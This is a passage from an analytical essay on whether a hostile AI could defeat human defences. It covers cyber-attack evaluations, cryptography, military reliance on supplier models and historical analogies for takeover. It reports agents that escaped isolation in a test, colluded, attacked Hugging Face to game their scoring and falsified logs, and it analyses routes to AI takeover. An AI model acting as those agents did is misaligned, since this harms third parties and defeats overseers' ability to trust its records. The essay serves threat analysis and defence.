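Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute's median was $168. At that price, attacking 10,000 similar networks would cost about $1.7 million, less than half the price of one Patriot interceptor. Careful design alone therefore imposed almost no cost on the attacker.

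However, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and no security team was watching. The lack of a security team matters most here, because RAND's hypothesis relies on detection as much as on denial. Real systems can also be harder to attack than simulated ones. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, set GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the "Elite" ones. Some defences were still holding in the autumn of 2026, but the trend gives little reason to rely on them for long.

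### What the Hugging Face break-in revealed about isolation

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a hacking test, each supposedly cut off from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers to OpenAI's offices along with a third from Redwood Research.

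Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they wanted to trick the program that scored them, not to take power. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but went ahead anyway. They also showed the kind of cooperation a hostile AI would need. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which helped them do things together that none could have done alone.

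Isolation failed because the agents shared a service that OpenAI had given them for ordinary work, and its designers hadn't built it to keep users apart. An air gap around a power station has the same problem, because engineers have to bring in software updates and take out readings, and whatever they use to do this connects the station to the outside.

The evidence on detection is mixed. Hugging Face noticed the intruders almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. This supports RAND's view, but METR describes a hack lasting several days, so detection didn't stop the agents at once. On OpenAI's side, the agents had been messaging one another since 8 July and attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. They had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7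 percent of the transcripts it checked, but it had so much to read that it relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

A defender who relies on detection therefore needs records that the attacker can't rewrite, such as a log sent over a one-way link to a separate machine. Defenders also increasingly need AI to read those records. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

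### Weaknesses in today's cryptography

Cryptography protects weapons as well as secrets. When a missile battery receives an order or a software update, it checks the *digital signature*, a code that only the genuine sender should be able to produce. An AI that could forge signatures might be able to send the battery false orders or updates without breaking into it.

Most of the cryptography that strangers use to communicate online relies on calculations that are easy to do but apparently very hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers takes a moment, but recovering them from the product could take longer than the age of the universe with any publicly known method on ordinary computers. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists. People trust these systems because generations of mathematicians have failed to break them, but that is weaker evidence now that AI has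 proved conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades.

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the official US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, are unaffected. Neither company has named the affected algorithms. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families, was at risk. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Prince alongside a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted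 data to read later.

The evidence for RAND's hypothesis is mixed. A limit on computation protects people only if it is real, and some of the limits that the internet relied on turned out to be weaker than people thought. But post-quantum cryptography, the next layer of defence, survived. People learned of the problem because companies reported it to the government, whereas a hostile AI would have kept it secret.

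The post-quantum layer may not last either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no working system used. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at finding such weaknesses, because the world is choosing its new algorithms now. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all of the hard problems that cryptography relies on. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that organisations should judge their readiness by how easily they can replace an algorithm, and shouldn't rely on any single one.

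The Observatory's worry about slow upgrades looks justified for weapons and less so for software companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems several years from now, but will do it by mid-2027 instead. Armies keep radars and missiles for decades. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports an NSA warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

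### Why the one-time pad is unaffected

The security of a one-time pad doesn't depend on a hard problem that an AI might solve. Alice and Bob share a key in advance, which is a list of random letters. To send a message, Alice counts A as 0, B as 1 and so on, and adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message. If she passes Z, she starts again from A. If the message is HOLD and the key is QXBM, she sends XLMP. Bob subtracts the key and reads HOLD.

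AIvan sees only XLMP. It could try all 456,976 possible four-letter keys in an instant, but that would just produce every possible four-letter message. The key QXBM gives HOLD, and the key SDVL gives FIRE. Every key was equally likely, so AIvan has no reason to prefer one to the other. In symbols, for any message m and intercepted text c,

P(m | c) = P(m).

Seeing the encrypted text doesn't change the probability of any message. The American mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949, and it holds even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The December discoveries can't weaken the pad, because they concern problems that it doesn't rely on. The pad is the clearest case of the hard limit that Vermeer and Heitzenrater are looking for.

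However, the key must be truly random, as long as everything Alice will ever send, and never used twice. The Soviet Union reused some pages of its pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of its secret traffic. Somebody also has to carry the key to Bob. A 1-terabyte drive holds enough key for a headquarters to send a megabyte of orders every day for about 2,700 years, but it would encrypt one drone's video, at 5 megabits per second, for less than three weeks. Pads therefore suit orders to missile crews much better than video from a battlefield full of cameras.

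Keeping a message secret also doesn't prove who sent it. For that, Alice and Bob need an authentication code. Some of these codes, too, are secure no matter how much computing power an attacker has, if Alice and Bob share enough random key.

Neither method protects the computers at each end. An AI that had taken over Alice's machine could read HOLD before she encrypted it, or send FIRE in her name. After the Zero Energy result, this looks like the easier attack. A careful defender might have a person encrypt the most important orders by hand, as spies once did. This is slow but leaves no computer to attack.

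### Whether AI will make software safer

Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws. Buterin hopes developers will use it to fix flaws before they release their software. In their January 2026 report on future warfare, Burdette and the other RAND researchers recommend that the US military use AI in ways that draw on cyber resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack.

How much this would help depends on who has the better AI. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and its developers use a tool that finds 90 of them, which they fix before release. An attacker with the same tool will find none of the remaining ten. An attacker whose tool can find 99 of the original 100 will still find nine, and one may be enough. Removing flaws therefore helps a lot against an attacker whose AI is only as good as the developers', but much less against a superintelligence.

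*Formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, could do better. If the proof is right, the program is free of a whole class of flaws, so no attacker can exploit them. A small, simple program can check the proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Formal verification has much the same appeal as the one-time pad, and similar gaps. The proof covers only what the specification describes, and it doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a password.

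The benefits may be slow to reach the places that matter most. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that some well-equipped companies may manage to verify all their software, but most organisations rely on old programs and have too few security staff. RAND's *Tipping the Cyber Balance* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded because a remote-access portal didn't require a second proof of identity. Better code wouldn't have prevented the attack. A utility that replaces 5 percent of its control equipment each year needs 20 years to replace all of it, and until then an attacker can look for the oldest equipment.

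Experts disagree about whether AI will favour cyber attackers or defenders. The Irregular Warfare Initiative expects it to help attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews nine common arguments for each side, lists 44 ways AI might change cyber conflict, and concludes that there is no single answer. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the possible changes significant and hard to measure.

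If the Irregular Warfare Initiative is right about the order, the danger is greatest in the next few years. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products or AI, so they have an interest in raising the alarm, but the Zero Energy result a few months later was consistent with their warning. A hostile AI that arrived in 2028 would face mostly old software, whereas by 2045 it might face a power grid whose control programs all came with proofs.

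### Weapons that run on somebody else's AI

Armies could avoid much of this by leaving weapons disconnected. An old howitzer has no network connection for an AI to use. But connected weapons are more effective, and commanders will be reluctant to give that up. The square law, which multiplies lethality by the square of the number of units, gives a rough estimate of the tradeoff. If networking doubles the lethality of each of an army's 1,000 drones, the army's strength rises from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000. If an AI then takes control of 300 of them, the army's strength falls to 2 × 700² = 980,000, slightly less than if it had never connected them. The army also has to fight the 300 drones it lost.

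Armed forces also increasingly use AI that they didn't train and can't fully inspect. A US legal dispute in 2026 was partly about this problem. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that the company was seeking a new hearing before all the court's judges (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

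The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

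The argument that the majority accepted applies to every supplier, because any company that trains a model can shape how it behaves. Replacing Anthropic with a competitor changes who has that influence without removing it. Neither court was deciding whether an AI might turn on the army using it, and the rulings don't measure how much the Pentagon depends on any one model. The Hugging Face break-in points to a deeper problem. OpenAI hadn't intended its agents to do what they did, and a contract that gives the Pentagon power over a supplier can't give that supplier full control of its model.

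An army could run a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, so that the company couldn't alter it remotely. The army would then be stuck with the copy's faults, including any harmful goals that testing had missed, and the supplier couldn't correct or withdraw it in an emergency. The supplier's influence worried the court's majority, but the army would want the supplier to have it if a model turned hostile. Using several suppliers would help if their models failed in different ways, though, as Demski points out, companies train their AIs with similar methods and data.

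The more an army relies on such software, the harder the software is to switch off. With Maven's help, US forces in the war with Iran struck targets faster than any staff working from paper maps could have. A headquarters that practised without Maven every month could at least keep fighting, though more slowly, while engineers checked whether the software was still trustworthy.

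## What the historical comparisons show

Nobody has fought a war with a hostile AI, so people who argue about one often turn to past wars between unequal sides. Those who expect humans to lose cite the Spanish conquests in the Americas and the 1991 Gulf War. Those who disagree cite Ethiopia's victory over Italy in 1896 and the American withdrawals from Vietnam and Afghanistan. Both sides can choose wars that fit their view, so a handful of examples is weak evidence for either.

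### Three small forces that won

Daniel Kokotajlo made the best-known comparison in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He was arguing against the idea that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He chose three conquerors from the early 16th century:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 people. Its inhabitants drove him out in 1520 with heavy losses, but he returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and took the city.
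- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor in an ambush and then ruled through puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the capital. The Spaniards took until 1572 to control the whole region.
- Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about 1,000 men. His enemies had gunpowder too, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did.

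Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world with only modest advantages in technology and cunning. This can happen even if the force knows little about the place at first and its leaders fight among themselves, as when Cortés fought a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Better software for drones, hacking and persuasion might therefore be enough for an AI, without any miracle weapons. Kokotajlo also suggests that the war might be between two groups of humans, one with AI advisers who end up in charge.

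Kokotajlo doesn't think weapons alone explain the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it. He thinks the Spaniards also had more experience of this kind of encounter. In a follow-up post, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he notes that Pizarro interviewed Cortés beforehand, while the Incas had no idea what had happened to the Aztecs.

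The military historian John Guilmartin thought the technological gap was much wider, because steel blades, horses and disciplined formations gave the Spaniards an enormous advantage in open battle. If so, these conquests are poor evidence for what a *small* lead can do. But in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo pointed out that the Aztecs still nearly wiped the Spaniards out several times, and that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

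### Disease and civil war

The main objection to Kokotajlo's argument was that smallpox had beaten the Aztecs and Incas. He at first conceded that his conclusion might apply only "in times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long history books, he withdrew the concession.

Before he started reading, Kokotajlo wrote down some predictions, including that he would end up giving Cortés more than a 10 percent chance of winning without smallpox. Afterwards he thought the chance was definitely above 10 percent and possibly above 50, mainly because Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and because the disease killed his allies as well as his enemies. Recording the predictions in advance was a good precaution, but Kokotajlo also judged them himself, largely from one 19th-century history by William Prescott. And if Cortés's chance without smallpox was between 10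 and 50 percent, he would probably have lost.

The dates partly support Kokotajlo. McCaa (1994) finds in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* that smallpox reached the coast in April or May 1520 and the capital only in September or October. By then Cortés had already entered the city, won over Tlaxcala, his most important ally, and suffered his worst defeat.

The claim that Cortés *ruled* Mexico is much weaker. It goes back to his own story that the emperor Montezuma surrendered to him in 1519. Matthew Restall, a historian at Pennsylvania State University, calls that story "one of human history's great lies", according to HistoryNet. He told Publishers Weekly (*Questioning the Conquest*, 2017) that many of the supposed facts about the meeting "were invented or propagated 500 years ago". Prescott's book is a bad place to check this. *Exorcising the Ghosts of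 Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024), a review of eight recent books on the conquests, treats Prescott as the source of much that historians have since had to correct.

Smallpox also helped Cortés by killing leaders on both sides. It killed Cuitlahuac, the Aztec ruler who had driven the Spaniards out, after a reign of only 80 days. New Aztec rulers usually raided subject towns to make sure of their loyalty, but his young successor had no time to do so, and Cortés won over many of those towns one by one. Among Cortés's allies, the disease killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan leader who had done most to keep his people loyal to the Spaniards. By Cortés's own account, local people then asked him to choose replacements for their dead chiefs. The epidemic therefore gave the Spaniards more power, because they were mostly immune while it killed leaders in both alliances.

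Historians disagree about how many people died. One revisionist called the 1520 outbreak mild. McCaa rejects this and puts the death rate well above what smallpox caused in Europe but below one half. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) gives a toll of 5 to 8 million. Kokotajlo has answered that even a 90 percent loss would have left the Aztecs vastly more numerous than the Spaniards, and a tenth of 5 million people is indeed still 1,000 for each of Cortés's original 500 men. But a society that has lost most of its leaders and farmers would probably be much less able to organise an army than an intact society of the same size.

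The evidence for Peru is thinner. Many historians think smallpox reached the Andes before Pizarro did, and *Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples* (1993) calls this one of the well-documented cases. But *Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez, 2013) finds the documents for any outbreak there before 1558 "both thin and contradictory". In 2026 researchers recovered smallpox genomes from two mummified Inca people in northern Chile, which CIDRAP's *Telltale DNA* describes as the first direct evidence that the Spanish brought the disease to the Inca. The remains date from between 1492 and 1631, according to Archaeology Magazine's *Smallpox Virus Detected in Inca Remains Came from Europe* (2026), so they don't show whether smallpox arrived before Pizarro.

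Nobody disputes that the Incas had just fought a civil war, whatever started it. Kokotajlo thinks this hardly weakens his argument, because civil wars are common, and an AI that could wait would probably find one. He also points out that Afonso had no help from plague or civil war. This is Kokotajlo's best reply on disease, but Afonso had an easier task, because he wanted only a few ports that ships could supply and defend, and he left the large empires behind them alone. He also failed to take one of those ports, Aden, which guarded the route into the Red Sea, when he attacked it in 1513.

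### What the allies wanted

Specialists object more strongly to the idea that a few hundred Spaniards conquered Mexico at all. Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1 percent of the force besieging the city. Kokotajlo's figures imply between 0.5 and 1.2 percent, so the two agree on the numbers but disagree about whose war it was. According to the publisher's summary of Restall's book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, local people saw the war as a civil war among themselves, in which the Spaniards were important but secondary.

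Cortés's allies decided for themselves when to fight. In late June 1521, the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of the company, and executed them on top of the main temple. Tens of thousands of allied soldiers then went home. They came back in July, when the defenders were retreating and starving. For this reason, Dyck calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. In the books he reviews, groups such as the Totonacs and Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because they saw them as useful against an old enemy.

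This weakens the claim that a small force can beat a large one, but it makes the comparison with AI more worrying. In his talk, Kokotajlo himself describes takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", with each victory bringing in more allies for the next. Many countries might accept an AI's offer of decisive help against a neighbour.

The AI's allies might also expect to control it afterwards. In August 1521, there were about 1,000 Spaniards in Mexico, and two of their local allies, the city-states of Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, looked much more likely to take charge. By Restall's count, the period of conquest lasted another 26 years. During that time, Spanish settlers kept arriving while epidemics kept killing the Spaniards' former allies and enemies. An AI with enough computers could bring in reinforcements much faster by copying itself.

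Kokotajlo says the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke treaties with them. The LessWrong essay *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* says the Spaniards gave their allies substantial long-term benefits. Both are partly right, since the Spaniards' ally Tlaxcala kept special privileges for generations but lost its independence.

The essay also draws a more hopeful lesson from Cortés, that humans might beat the first AI to attack. Cortés attacked early because he was afraid that another Spaniard would conquer Mexico first, and he could easily have lost. An AI that expected stronger rivals might also attack before it was ready. The Aztecs did beat Cortés in June 1520, but they failed to destroy what was left of his force, and Tenochtitlán fell 14 months later.

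### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo rejects the objection that he cherry-picked conquerors like Cortés, whom people remember because he won. He points out that three such conquerors came from the same small corner of Europe within about 30 years. He had never heard of the third, Afonso, but expected such a case to exist and found him by looking for one. He also thinks the conquistadors had few failures. When a listener asked about this after his talk, he said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

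One of those failures is very informative because its leader, Pánfilo de Narváez, had come to arrest Cortés in 1520 and knew what Cortés had achieved. In 1528 Narváez landed in Florida and marched inland with about 300 men, who had the same kinds of weapons as Cortés's men. They found no rich capital to seize and no large group of allies, and the local people attacked them and stopped feeding them. Four survivors reached Mexico City eight years later.

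Pedro de Alvarado had fought beside Cortés and led the invasion of Guatemala, so he had as much experience as anyone. In 1534 he took an expedition to the northern Inca empire. Many of the people with him, including Indigenous people he had forced to come, died crossing the snow-covered Andes. According to Dyck's review, the rest arrived to find that another Spaniard had already founded a city there. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 and had lost it by 1556.

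The largest failure came in 1578, when King Sebastian of Portugal invaded Morocco with around 20,000 men and the support of a deposed sultan. At Alcácer Quibir, a bigger Moroccan army with its own guns and cavalry killed or captured nearly all of them. Sebastian died in the battle, and within two years the king of Spain had taken the Portuguese throne. Sebastian had European weapons, a local ally and a divided enemy, all of which had helped Cortés. But the Moroccans had fought Portuguese armies for more than a century and knew what to expect.

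These failures suggest that a conqueror also needed a central government to take over. The Aztec and Inca empires had capitals, tax systems and rulers whom people were used to obeying. The Maya had many small states instead, and Spain didn't capture the last independent Maya kingdom until 1697. The modern world has nearly 200 governments, which makes it more like the Maya in this respect. But many of those governments rely on the same few cloud companies and software suppliers, which might give an AI a central point to seize, as the Aztec capital did for Spain.

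The failed expeditions matter less if many AIs try, since only one has to succeed. If 3 out of 15 expeditions succeeded, five independent attempts at the same odds would have a 67 percent chance of producing at least one conquest. The total of 15 is little more than a guess. Even so, counting the failed expeditions makes any one hostile AI look less dangerous, but it is only weak evidence that humans would beat all of them.

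### The 1991 Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's example, the 1991 Gulf War, is a better test of technology because both armies were large and modern. He writes in Situational Awareness that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, so an attacker would normally need three to five times as many soldiers. The US-led coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. That is 68 to 171 Iraqi deaths for each coalition death, and about 97 Iraqi tanks lost for each coalition tank.

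About half of the 292 died in accidents or from other causes outside combat, so the ratio of combat deaths favoured the coalition even more. Estimates of Iraqi deaths vary a lot, though, and some are far below 20,000. The tank ratio looks much larger than the Me 262's ninefold advantage, but it includes tanks that aircraft destroyed or crews had abandoned.

Aschenbrenner also says that the coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers. That may have been true on paper, but the coalition far outnumbered the Iraqis by the time the ground war began. Coalition aircraft had bombed them for more than five weeks, and huge numbers had deserted. A US congressional committee estimated in 1992 that about 183,000 Iraqi soldiers were left to face some 700,000 coalition troops. Under the square law, a 3.8-to-one advantage in numbers would make the coalition nearly 15 times as strong, even if its soldiers and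 weapons were no better. Technology contributed to that numerical advantage, because the bombing caused many of the desertions.

Stephen Biddle offered another explanation in a 1996 article on the war. US Marines attacked in M60A1 tanks, a design from the early 1960s, and still lost very few of them, so the newest equipment can't be the whole explanation. Biddle argued that the coalition won so easily because its technology let it exploit Iraqi mistakes. Iraqi crews often piled loose sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them in. The sand couldn't stop a tank shell, but it showed the Americans where to aim. Iraqi units also failed to post lookouts. In simulations of one tank battle, American losses rose sharply if either the Iraqis avoided these mistakes or the Americans lost their technical advantages.

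If Biddle is right, a lead of 20 or 30 years doesn't produce a ratio of 97 to one against every opponent. Ukrainian and Russian soldiers have learned to dig in, spread out and hide, so an AI would find them harder to destroy than the Iraqi army of 1991. But the AI would probably be very good at finding mistakes, and most of the world's armies haven't fought a major war in decades.

The coalition also spent more than five months bringing troops and equipment into Saudi Arabia, so it didn't begin the war with a small foothold. It had Saudi permission and used modern ports that Iraq left almost untouched. Like the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument, the war is therefore a better comparison for a contest between states than for a fight with an AI that first had to acquire an army.

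The coalition was also only trying to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. When the United States returned in 2003 to replace Iraq's government, it took Baghdad in three weeks and lost about 140 soldiers before President Bush announced the end of major combat, but it lost more than 4,000 in the years that followed.

### Adwa, Vietnam and Afghanistan

At Adwa on 1 March 1896, the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II destroyed an Italian colonial army. Italy was the richer and more industrial country, but its commander had only about 17,000 men, many of them Eritreans, against roughly 100,000 Ethiopians. By the square law, each soldier on the Italian side would have had to be about 35 times as effective as an Ethiopian to match them. Most of the Ethiopians had rifles, including some that Italy had supplied a few years earlier. The Italians also had bad maps, and their brigades lost touch with each other during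 a night march, so Menelik could defeat them separately.

Ethiopia won at Adwa because it had large numbers, had bought modern weapons in time and caught the Italian army divided. All three advantages could also help against an AI. Political limits on Italy don't explain the result, since politicians in Rome had, if anything, pushed their general to attack. Politics does explain the peace that followed, which a new Italian government made after the old one fell. Almost 40 years later, in 1935, Mussolini sent a far larger army with aircraft and poison gas, and it took the Ethiopian capital in seven months. Defenders who beat an AI's first attack might have much less time before a stronger one.

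In Vietnam, the United States had about 540,000 troops at its peak in 1969. Around 58,000 Americans died, compared with about 1.1 million communist fighters by Vietnam's own later count. American forces won most of the large battles but left in 1973, and the government they had supported fell two years later. Many American voters no longer thought the war was worth fighting, and US leaders had not invaded North Vietnam, partly because they feared China would join in. An AI would have no voters or grieving families, so it could keep fighting after losses that would make a democracy give up. It might still have good reason to fear a nuclear-armed country that hadn't yet joined the war.

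Casualties explain less about the outcome in Afghanistan. About 2,500 American service members died there in 20 years, fewer than in some single months of the Second World War. The Taliban could rest and recruit in Pakistan. The United States had trained and paid for an Afghan army that was much larger than the Taliban on paper, but that army collapsed as American troops left in 2021, and the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August. An AI that ruled through human police and officials could lose control in the same way if those people stopped believing it would win.

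A more ruthless attacker might do better, but the record is mixed. The Soviet Union had no free elections, and its war in Afghanistan in the 1980s killed hundreds of thousands of civilians, but the Soviets still withdrew in 1989 after losing about 15,000 soldiers. The political scientist Jason Lyall compared democracies and dictatorships fighting insurgents and found little sign that democracies did worse, which suggests that elections and public opinion aren't the main reason strong armies lose these wars. Strong armies also struggle to tell fighters from civilians, which an AI with good enough surveillance might be able to do.

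These three wars were chosen as selectively as Kokotajlo's. Ivan Arreguín-Toft, another political scientist, tried to avoid this problem by counting nearly 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was far stronger. The stronger side won about 70 percent of them but fewer than half of those after 1950. This count is better evidence than a few selected wars, and it shows that being stronger does not guarantee victory. However, most of the weaker sides that won did so by outlasting an enemy that could withdraw to its own country.

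An AI's data centres might be in the country it was fighting over, so it might not be able to withdraw as a foreign army can. Insurgents in Vietnam and Afghanistan could also rely on the stronger side wanting a functioning society after the war, with farmers, taxpayers and a friendly government. An AI would want something similar only while it depended on human workers. After that, it could ignore the population, drive people off the land it wanted or kill them, and the history of insurgency would be a poor guide.

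Cortés also knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, whereas an AI could have read most of what people have published about their own armies, laws and quarrels. People know much less about how an AI thinks. But modern governments have at least read about what AI agents did to Hugging Face, while the Incas had never heard what happened to the Aztecs.

| Case | Numbers | Technology | Allies | Knowledge | Need for the defeated population | What it lacks as a comparison |
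|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | About 500 men against an empire of millions | Steel, horses and cannons against stone weapons | Over 99% of the besieging army | Little at first, but he learned quickly | High: workers and soldiers | Defenders with similar weapons |
| Pizarro | 168 men against a larger empire | Much the same as Cortés | Inca factions and puppet rulers | Advice from Cortés; the Incas had no warning | High: workers | A united defender |
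| Afonso | About 1,000 men, usually outnumbered | Better ships, similar guns | Local rivals of his enemies | Long Portuguese experience | Low: he wanted ports | The conquest of whole empires |
| Gulf War | The attacker had more troops by the ground war | A lead of 20 to 30 years, by Aschenbrenner's estimate | A coalition of more than 30 countries | Far better reconnaissance | None: the coalition left Iraq's government in place | An attacker with a small foothold |
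| Adwa | The invader was outnumbered about six to one | Modern rifles on both sides | Eritrean troops fought for Italy | Bad Italian maps | High: Italy wanted a colony | An attacker with much better weapons |
| Vietnam | Over 500,000 US troops at the peak | A large US lead | Local governments and foreign backers on both sides | The US struggled to find its enemy | High: the US wanted a stable ally | An attacker that doesn't mind losses |
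| Afghanistan | The US-backed side was larger on paper | A very large US lead | An Afghan army that collapsed | The US struggled to tell fighters from civilians | High: the US wanted a friendly government | An attacker with nowhere to withdraw to |
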